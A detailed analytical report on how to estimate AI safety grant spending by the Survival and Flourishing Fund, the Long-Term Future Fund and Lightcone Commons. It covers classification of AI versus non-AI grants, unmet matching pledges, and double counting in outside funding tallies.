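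The table lists a 2025 recommendation of $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for example, which works on both AI and biosecurity, but it doesn't show how much was meant for each. Splitting the amount in half is a reasonable convention, but the centre could have spent nearly all of it on one area.

Rows that name a team make AI grants easier to separate. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes, had one row of $99,000 for general support. In 2025 it had $28,000 for its AI Strategy Team and $166,000 for its Worldview Investigation Team, so someone adding up AI grants could count the $28,000 and consider the $166,000 separately. Even then, a grant to one team can free up the organisation's other money for a different team.

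### Whether earlier rounds were more mixed

García also classified the 2024 round, more quickly and with less effort to separate organisations that do several kinds of work. His impression from the two years was that SFF had moved towards AI. He thought AI had been the largest cause in earlier years too, but not a majority, and that SFF had then given more to nuclear risk, general disaster resilience, other policy work and research on which causes to prioritise. He hadn't analysed those rounds in the same depth.

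The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists enough detail to test this. Five recipients clearly worked on AI: Ought, AI Impacts, Modeling Cooperation, The Future Society and a conference on AI ethics. They received $480,000 of the round's $2.01 million. Another $660,000 went to six groups that might count as partly AI:

- the Center for Applied Rationality, $200,000
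- the Median Group, a small research group, $170,000
- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, $110,000
- a British parliamentary group on future generations, $80,000
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, $70,000
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, $30,000

The remaining $870,000 went to other causes. The Longevity Research Institute received $300,000, more than any AI group. Other grants included $150,000 for the mathematics researchers at the Topos Institute, $140,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), $100,000 for a meditation project and $60,000 for the Charter Cities Institute.

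One round could be unusual, so the next table adds a second, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column counts half of the money for grants that are partly about AI.

| Round | Clearly AI | Partly AI | Other | Range for AI | AI share, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 24–57% | 40% |
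| 2020-H2 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 0.54 | 40–85% | 63% |
| 2025 (García) | 28.17 | 2.46 | 3.61 | 82–89% | 86% |

The 2019 round supports García's main claim, since AI was the largest cause but probably not a majority. The 2020 round is less clear. More than a third of its money went to two AI groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ($779,000) and MIRI ($543,000). AI already had a majority if the mixed groups spent about half their money on it. Neither round has a recipient devoted mainly to nuclear weapons, so any larger funding for nuclear work must have come in other rounds or through groups that cover several risks.

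The ranges for the early rounds are wide because so many recipients were general research or community organisations. If a group worked on several risks in 2019 but works only on AI today, a compiler who classifies it by its current website would also make the 2019 round look more focused on AI than it was.

SFF became more focused on AI while also increasing its support for other causes. Between the 2019 round and 2025, its recommendations for groups clearly working on AI grew almost sixtyfold, while those for clearly different causes rose from $0.87 million to $3.61 million.

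The 2024 table fits the same trend. Eleven recipients that worked mainly outside AI received recommendations totaling about $1.2 million, or 6% of the round. They included SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint Biosecurity ($460,000 together), the Topos Institute ($213,000) and ALLFED ($113,000). Groups that cover several risks, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($1,083,000) and Global Shield ($424,000), are harder to classify.

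The trend also differs by cause. Grants to SecureBio and SecureDNA rose from $382,000 in 2024 to $2,254,000 in 2025, mostly because of one large grant to SecureDNA. An estimate that applies García's 86% to another year could therefore be off by several percentage points, even if SFF's priorities hadn't changed.

The total for 2019 also needs correcting. The rows in the 2019 announcement add up to exactly $2.01 million, including $1.09 million directly from Tallinn that is missing from SFF's running table. The third-quarter round is therefore separate, and adding it brings the 2019 total to $2.89 million.

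### AI fairness and catastrophic risk

A grant that is clearly about AI may still have little to do with catastrophic risk. The clearest examples come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, whose Recommenders gave $2.26 million in 2024 and $1.80 million in 2025. The fund's 2026 application guide describes the track's aim as using AI "to empower the disempowered". The fund worries that AI could otherwise concentrate wealth and power among a few people.

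Much of the 2024 money went to academic and legal groups that SFF's other Recommenders did not support. The largest Fairness Track recommendations that year were:

- $419,000 for the AI Objectives Institute
- $365,000 for Emma Pierson at Berkeley, who uses machine learning to study inequality and health
- $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab
- $296,000 for the Basis Research Institute
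- $258,000 for a group called JUSTICE

Seven recipients, including the last four on this list, received money only from the Fairness Track. Their $1.45 million was 64% of what the track gave.

In 2025 the Fairness Track's choices overlapped much more with those of other Recommenders. It recommended $318,000 for GovAI and $170,000 for FAR.AI, both of which also received money from other Recommenders. Only three recipients relied entirely on the track: the AI & Democracy Foundation, Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, and a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Together they received $506,000, or 28% of the track's total.

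Subtracting the whole track would therefore remove some work on catastrophic risk. Subtracting only the groups funded exclusively through it is better, but can still remove a group that works on both kinds of harm. If García counted all of these groups as AI, his $29.4 million figure would fall to $28.9 million without the three exclusive recipients, or to $27.6 million without the whole track. For 2024, the same two methods would remove 8% or 12% of the round, so the definition mattered more that year.

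Neither method counts all the fairness money, because the Fairness Track's Recommenders also influence SFF's simulated evaluator. In 2024 the evaluator added $119,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, although the Main and Freedom Tracks gave the institute nothing.

The tracks that applicants flag are an even worse guide to what a grant is for. In 2025, applicants who flagged only the Fairness Track received $3.6 million, twice what that track's Recommenders gave, and those who flagged both special tracks received $10.71 million. Counting all of this as fairness spending would include many grants that had little to do with fairness.

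### García's AI figure without unmet pledges

García's AI figure includes conditional money, since almost all of the year's $9.71 million in Matching Pledges was for AI groups. SecureDNA, SecureBio, Ovelle Bio, Metaculus and the Vitalism Charity Project had no Matching Pledges.

The calculation below treats every pledge as AI money and counts only MIRI's listed pledge as met, because MIRI is the only recipient that has reported a full match.

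| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| García's average for AI | 29.40 |
| Subtract all Matching Pledges | −9.71 |
| AI total if nobody had met the conditions | 19.69 |
| Add MIRI's listed pledge | +1.39 |
| **AI total with only MIRI's pledge met** | **21.08** |

So the 2025 AI figure is between $21.1 million and $29.4 million, depending on how many other recipients met their conditions. Both figures assume that Tallinn completes all the standard grants. If the whole round paid out at least $30 million, as seems likely, then no more than about $4.9 million of pledges went unpaid, and the AI figure is at least $24.5 million.

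Treating all the pledges as AI money makes the lower figure slightly too low. About $0.56 million of the pledges went to groups that García might have counted as partly or entirely outside AI, such as the Effective Institutions Project and the Topos Institute. Allowing for this would add at most $0.3 million to the lower figure. Speculation Grants that exceeded the recommendations for three AI recipients (the Center for AI Safety, the Secure AI Project and the researcher James Payor) would add another $0.29 million.

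Whether recipients met their pledges matters much more than how García classified the recipients. His minimum and maximum for AI differ by about $2.5 million, while the pledges leave a gap of $8.3 million. Unmet pledges would also reduce AI's share of the round, because the non-AI grants were mostly unconditional. If only MIRI's pledge were met, that share would be 81% instead of 86%.

### The LTFF's AI share

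No comparable classification exists for the LTFF, and its last two payout reports don't give totals by cause. Caleb Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund had a broad official scope but "over the last few years" had become "mostly focused on AI risk". "Mostly" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

The older reports suggest that AI was already a large part of the fund's spending, since more than half of the July 2018 round went to MIRI. The fund continued to support other work, including a forecasting tournament on existential risk that received $200,000, about a fifth of the $982,469 total in the July 2021 report.

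The fund still made some large grants outside AI in 2022 and early 2023. Bergal and colleagues highlighted three grants from this period: $316,000 for SERI MATS, $72,000 for a retreat on AI alignment, and $200,000 for the prediction market platform Manifold. The fund also gave $22,000 for meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and, according to the longer write-up, $71,000 for work on prediction market regulation.

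The next report's highlights lean further towards AI. Zhang and colleagues described five AI grants worth $302,405 and a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. Zhang thought the biotechnology grant might have been among the fund's three most effective biosecurity grants of the year, so the fund was evidently still making other biosecurity grants. Because the managers chose which grants to highlight, we can't use the highlights to reliably estimate AI's share of the fund's grants in either period.

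Classifying the individual grants would give a better estimate. This is easier for the LTFF than for SFF in one respect, because the LTFF usually described the work it was paying for. But searching the descriptions for "AI" would miss important AI safety grants. For example, it would miss Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, whose description mentions "shard theory and RL mechanistic interpretability research", and a $40,000 grant for a publication about steering language models.

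A manager's reasons for a grant can also differ from its description. Linchuan Zhang supported Manifold mainly because it was a strong software team that wanted to do useful work, and said the value of prediction markets wasn't the deciding factor. Those reasons would put the grant closer to developing talent than to forecasting, the category its description suggests. The description is more useful for estimating spending because it records what the grantees planned to do with the money.

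Withheld grants, which can't be classified, made up about 12% of what the LTFF paid from January 2022 to April 2023 and 10% over the following eleven months. If 80% of the other money in the first period went to AI, AI's share of the total would be between 71% (if none of the withheld grants were for AI) and 82% (if all of them were). Anonymised grants are easier to classify because the reports still describe the work.

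If the grants have not all been classified, a yearly estimate can use the LTFF's total as an upper limit for its AI spending. The possible error is modest in dollars because the fund was small. Raising the assumed AI share from 70% to 90% would add about $1.8 million to the estimate for 2022 and less than $0.8 million for 2025, based on a rough estimate of $3.8 million for the 2025 total.

The LTFF's final grants should be easier to label as AI or non-AI, because Parikh expected most of the remaining money to support work on shaping advanced AI. The Transformative AI Fund will focus mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance, according to the EA Funds launch post. It may also make a few grants on subjects such as digital sentience, which would count as AI but not as catastrophic risk.

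### The 2026 theme rounds

SFF, by contrast, added three theme rounds in 2026 of $2–4 million each on subjects other than AI safety, with separate Recommenders who know those subjects. According to its 2026 guide, the rounds were meant for projects that might not have found support in earlier rounds.

- **Climate change:** clean energy, carbon capture, farming, ecosystem restoration and policy
- **Animal welfare:** better treatment of animals, legislation, alternative proteins and research on communication between species
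- **Human self-enhancement and empowerment:** technologies that improve people's bodies and minds, and philosophical research on how to use them

SFF gives an AI-related reason for each theme. AI could speed up clean energy or increase demand for power, and how people treat animals now could influence how AI systems treat sentient beings later. The reason for self-enhancement is the most direct, since SFF sees greater human intelligence as a way for people to keep pace with AI.

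These reasons explain why an AI safety donor might support the rounds, but they don't make the grants AI safety spending. SFF says the climate and animal rounds are open to projects unrelated to AI. A solar energy project would belong under climate even if Tallinn's interest in it came from thinking about AI. Some theme grants may still count as AI safety spending, such as those for research on how AI systems value animals, so a compiler should check the recipients once SFF publishes them.

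The theme rounds make SFF's headline total a weaker measure of AI spending. The Main Round came to $63.64 million, of which roughly $55 million went to AI if García's 86% still held. The theme rounds would raise the year's total to $70–76 million. If none of the theme-round money went to AI, AI's share would fall to 72–78%, and the headline total would overstate AI spending by $15–21 million.

The 86% is only a placeholder for 2026. Moskovitz's $29 million may have gone to a different mix of causes from Tallinn's money. The theme rounds could also change the Main Round, because the people who approve Speculation Grants can send an application to a theme round if they think it has a better chance there. A longevity or fertility project that would have competed in the 2025 round might now go to the self-enhancement round. The Main Round could then be more focused on AI than in 2025, even as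 SFF's overall giving became broader.

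## Money counted twice and how outside tallies treat it

Adding SFF's yearly total to the LTFF's gives too high a figure, even after removing every non-AI grant, because SFF has recommended grants to the LTFF and to other funds that regrant the money. The overlap is small relative to the field as a whole but large relative to the LTFF's own grants. In 2026, Lightcone Commons, a platform that several funders share, added another list on which the same dollars can appear.

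### The 2023 total with and without the overlap

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $564,000 for the LTFF in the second half of 2023, and Lightspeed Grants recommended another $197,659. The LTFF had no Speculation Grant in that round, so the intended amount is the sum, $761,659.

The next table removes this money from a 2023 total, in millions of dollars. The LTFF figure is the estimate based on decision dates.

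| | Including Lightspeed | Without Lightspeed |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's 2023 rounds | 42.29 | 32.67 |
| LTFF grants | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| Simple sum | 48.06 | 38.44 |
| Money for the LTFF | −0.76 | −0.56 |
| **Total without the overlap** | **47.30** | **37.88** |

If the SFF total leaves out Lightspeed, only SFF's own $564,000 should be subtracted. The $197,659 isn't in that total, so subtracting it too would make the result slightly too low.

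The correction lowers the larger 2023 sum by 1.6%, which is less than the uncertainty in the LTFF's own figure for the year. It matters more for 2021, when SFF's tables list $2.09 million from Tallinn for the LTFF. Removing that overlap lowers the two funds' combined total for the year by 9%, from $24.08 million to $21.99 million.

Single years are harder to correct than longer periods, because a fund can hold a donation for months. Suppose the LTFF received $500,000 from SFF in December and granted all of it the following spring. A simple sum would show $500,000 in both years. Removing SFF's grant to the LTFF counts the money in the year it reached a project, while removing $500,000 of LTFF grants counts it in the year the donor gave it. Either method works if the compiler uses it consistently. Removing SFF's grant is much easier, because the LTFF pooled its donations and its records don't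 show whose money paid for which project.

SFF lists its grant to the LTFF as general support, so some of it could have paid for running costs. That part would not appear among the LTFF's grants, so it would not be counted twice. The $761,659 is therefore an upper limit on the overlap from that round.

### Open Philanthropy's money in the LTFF

The overlap is much larger in a tally that also includes Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) reported that the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Money from SFF and Lightspeed brings the total to $3.86 million, or two thirds of what the LTFF probably granted that year. A tally that already counts these three funders in full might need to add only about $1.9 million for the LTFF, although the LTFF may have spent some of the donations later.

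Open Philanthropy also gave EA Funds $7.783 million over two years for regranting by two of its funds. To remove the overlap, a compiler has to split that amount between the two funds and spread it over the period in which they gave it away. Subtracting all of it from the LTFF's 2023 grants would give a negative number. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was no longer paying for EA Funds' grants, so this overlap mainly affects earlier years.

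### Other regranters in SFF's tables

The LTFF isn't the only fund that SFF has supported. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended:

- $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which Caleb Parikh also runs
- $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, the adviser to donors
- $90,000 for Manifund, a crowdfunding platform that often hosts AI safety projects

These recommendations all came from the Main Track and total $1.14 million, or 6% of the $19.01 million recommended that year. They don't overlap with the LTFF's grants, so a tally of SFF and the LTFF alone needs no correction for them. A tally that also includes the smaller funds as separate entries could count this money twice.

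The amount to subtract probably differs by recipient. The ARM Fund exists to make grants, so it likely passed on most of its money. Longview employs advisers and Manifund runs a website, and either could have spent general support on its own staff. If either did, subtracting the whole $1.14 million would remove money that appears only in SFF's table.

The receiving charity for the ARM Fund's grant was the American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which became the LTFF's parent again in 2025. Someone searching SFF's tables by charity could therefore mistake a grant to the ARM Fund for one to the LTFF.

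### How Lightcone Commons combines several funders

Lightcone Commons is a newer source of overlap. Oliver Habryka (2026) introduced it in *Lightcone Commons* as a way for funders to share applications, follow evaluators they trust and split the cost of projects they all like. It runs on a version of the S-Process and is open to donors who give away at least $100,000 a year.

Each funder submits an order in which to fund projects or evaluators. If several funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $90,000, while another has $2 million and would give it up to $60,000. They split the first $60,000 five to one, so the larger funder pays $50,000 and the smaller one $10,000. The larger funder then covers the next $30,000 alone. The project gets $90,000, not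 the $150,000 sum of the two funders' limits.

Before the first round, Habryka gave a tentative list of budgets and warned that funders could still join or withdraw.

| Funder | Planned budget, $ million |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About 5 |
| An anonymous donor | At least 3 |
| A second anonymous donor | At least 2 |
| LTFF | About 2 |
| ARM Fund | About 2 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About 0.2 |
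| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About 0.1 |
| **Total** | **About 24.3** |

The total is near the top of the $15–25 million range that Habryka expected the round to distribute. It was less certain than it looks, because Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders providing another $10 million. Together, the others had about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, they would have had roughly $9.3 million, slightly too little to meet Tallinn's condition.

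Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. A yearly total should use that report's figures instead of the planned budgets.

Decisions on the platform are closer to payments than SFF's recommendations are. Once funders lock in their grants, they promise to send the money within two months, and Habryka bars them from later rounds if they don't. He planned to announce the first round's grants by about 23 October 2026, so most of the money should go out before the end of the year.

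### Where the first round overlaps with other records

The LTFF's $2 million is the clearest overlap. It comes from the roughly $2.8 million that the fund's managers kept control of when the LTFF closed, and it counts toward both the platform's total and the LTFF's estimated $5.0 million for 2026. If the budgets had been distributed as planned, adding the two totals would give $29.3 million for grants worth only $27.3 million. Listing the ARM Fund separately would create a second overlap of about $2 million.

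Some of the ARM Fund's money could be counted three times. If the fund still held part of SFF's 2024 grant, those dollars would be in SFF's total for 2024, the ARM Fund's own grants for 2026 and the platform's first round.

Tallinn's $10 million is probably separate from the $34.10 million listed for him in SFF's 2026 Main Round. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF's process four times and evaluated grants for the new platform, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the platform complements SFF. But SFF could include the platform's grants in its own announcement, as it did with Lightspeed's in 2023, so a compiler should check for this before adding the two amounts.

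The platform also lets funders appoint people to make small grants between rounds. As with SFF's Speculation Grants, adding these to a project's later allocation would count money twice, because the first part of that allocation refills the appointed person's budget. Habryka expected SFF's Speculators would probably be able to spend some of their budgets on the platform's applicants too, which would put SFF money into the same projects.

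Fees create a smaller gap between what funders pay and what projects receive. Evaluators get 2% of the grants they recommend and the platform charges 3%, both on top of the grants. At the full rate, $20 million of grants would cost funders $21 million, although Habryka offers discounts to large funders. Lightcone waived the fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka had a role in both. A commenter on the post from EA Funds welcomed the waiver but said the bigger conflict is over who gets the grants, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

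### Recommended amounts that compilers call spending

Outside tallies often describe SFF's and the LTFF's recommended amounts as money spent. McAleese's overview, first published in July 2023 and updated in January 2025, is an example detailed enough to check. He wrote that SFF "spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023" and that the LTFF granted $6.67 million, of which he attributed about $4.3 million to AI safety.

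One of McAleese's examples, $882,000 for Apollo Research, shows where the SFF figure comes from. SFF's table for the second half of 2023 lists $277,169 for Apollo through Lightspeed, $490,000 through SFF and $115,331 through the company that runs SFF's operations, which add up to $882,500. The Lightspeed amount includes a second instalment of $37,669 that had not gone out with the first, so at least part of the money McAleese called "spent" was still a recommendation when SFF published it.

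McAleese said he had included Lightspeed in SFF's total, so his $30 million figure is best compared with the $42.29 million that SFF announced for the year. The implied AI share of 71% is plausible because it falls between the shares for the 2020 and 2025 rounds. Anyone who lists Lightspeed separately would need to subtract its AI grants from his figure to avoid counting them twice.

His LTFF figure of $6.67 million for 2023 also looks like the amount recommended, not the amount paid. Dividing the fund's recommended totals by year, using the dates of its public grants, gives about $6.45 million for 2023, while the estimate for paid grants is $5.77 million. He assumed that about two thirds of the grants were for AI safety. Two thirds of the paid estimate is about $3.8 million, roughly $0.5 million less than he reported for AI safety.

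Someone compiling grant totals can also pick up a figure that is neither the amount recommended nor the amount paid. The header of the LTFF's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of $12.6 million, which is between the recommended and paid amounts in the text. A program that collected header totals would overstate payments by $0.44 million for the 16 months the report covers.

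### How compilers remove duplicates

McAleese avoided the largest overlap by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from its total. He noted that SFF had also made significant donations to the LTFF but didn't mention removing those. If he left them in, removing them would lower the total in his 2023 chart by at most $0.76 million, which is within the rounding of "about $30 million."

His list of smaller sources contains another possible duplicate. He estimated that members of Giving What We Can contribute about $1 million a year to AI safety, and he named the LTFF as one of the funds they can give through. His chart leaves out these smaller sources, so this duplicate does not appear there. Adding the $1 million to the chart would count some donations twice, once when members gave them to the LTFF and again when the LTFF granted them.

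Rubens's historical data on effective altruism funding also removes overlaps with Open Philanthropy from Open Philanthropy's figures. An earlier tally that Rubens set out to update instead dropped any GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy had helped fund. Rubens objected that this removes too much when a grant has several donors. The objection applies even more strongly to the LTFF. The LTFF pooled its donations, so dropping every grant that contained some Open Philanthropy money could erase most of the fund's record for 2022 and 2023. Rubens didn't describe a similar correction for SFF's money in the LTFF. If that overlap remains, removing it would lower the combined figure by up to $2.09 million for 2021 and $0.76 million for 2023, before Rubens's adjustment for inflation.

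The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, warns that some money may be counted in more than one of its rows but says this shouldn't change the overall picture much. That is fair for a total of the whole field, but the overlap could distort comparisons between small funds, since up to two thirds of the LTFF's 2023 grants could also be in the totals of larger funders.

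### Partial years, plans and projections

McAleese's page combines figures from different dates. Its lifetime total for the LTFF, "about $20 million", fits the spring of 2023, when the fund's reports add up to about $21 million. That total was out of date when the page was updated in January 2025, since the fund had already paid nearly $24 million by the end of 2023. The page also kept the LTFF's plan to spend $8.4 million in 2024. The rough estimate for that year, based on the fund's lifetime total, is about $5.1 million, so counting the plan as actual spending would overstate the LTFF's giving by about $3.3 million.

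McAleese thought his chart was probably conservative because it mostly left out smaller funds, individual donors, universities and companies. He also warned that Open Philanthropy's totals jump from year to year because it records large multi-year grants all at once. SFF's and the LTFF's totals jump for the same reason, though their grants are usually smaller.

Doubling a half-year figure, as Rubens did for GiveWell's 2025 grants, would give a badly wrong estimate for SFF, which now announces nearly all its money in one round. The estimate would have been zero before the 2025 results came out and $69.84 million afterwards, instead of $34.92 million.

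Rubens also converted older amounts into 2025 dollars, which makes them higher than in the funds' own records. If prices were 20% higher in 2025 than in 2021, for instance, SFF's $19.37 million for 2021 would become $23.24 million. Combining Rubens's figures for early years with SFF's for recent years would therefore understate SFF's growth.

Rubens's separate breakdown of spending on catastrophic risks uses only Open Philanthropy's grants. Adding SFF's 2025 round and the rough LTFF estimate would raise the breakdown's 2025 figure by about $38.7 million before removing any overlap. Rubens described the 2025 figures as rough and withdrew some of the first conclusions after adding more funders. The added data made 2024 and 2025 more complete but harder to compare with earlier years.

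The largest of these tallies comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who is critical of campaigns about AI's existential risks. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that a small circle of donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing those risks. Her October 2026 map totals nearly $3 billion, but it combines past grants with recommendations and projections, so the difference between the two figures can't be read as money that organisations received in the intervening year.

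SFF and the LTFF can account for only a small part of the larger figure. SFF's records through 2025, its 2026 Main Round and the LTFF's lifetime grants add up to about $252 million, or a little over 8% of $3 billion. The part that was still unpaid in October 2026 is smaller again. At most, it would include:

- $63.64 million from SFF's 2026 Main Round
- $8.3 million in 2025 Matching Pledges that recipients hadn't publicly reported meeting
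- $12 million for the 2026 theme rounds
- $20 million for the lab inspection prize

Even if the map included all of this money, removing it would lower the total of nearly $3 billion by about $104 million, or 3.5%. Most of the uncertainty in the total must come from other funders.

Counting both donors and funds could cause an error of similar size. Tallinn reported giving about $120 million in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 combined, and most of it also appears in SFF's records. A map that added one entry for Tallinn and another for SFF would count roughly $100 million twice. Tracing grants back to the original donors, as Weiss-Blatt does, prevents this only if the total leaves out the funds that passed the money on.
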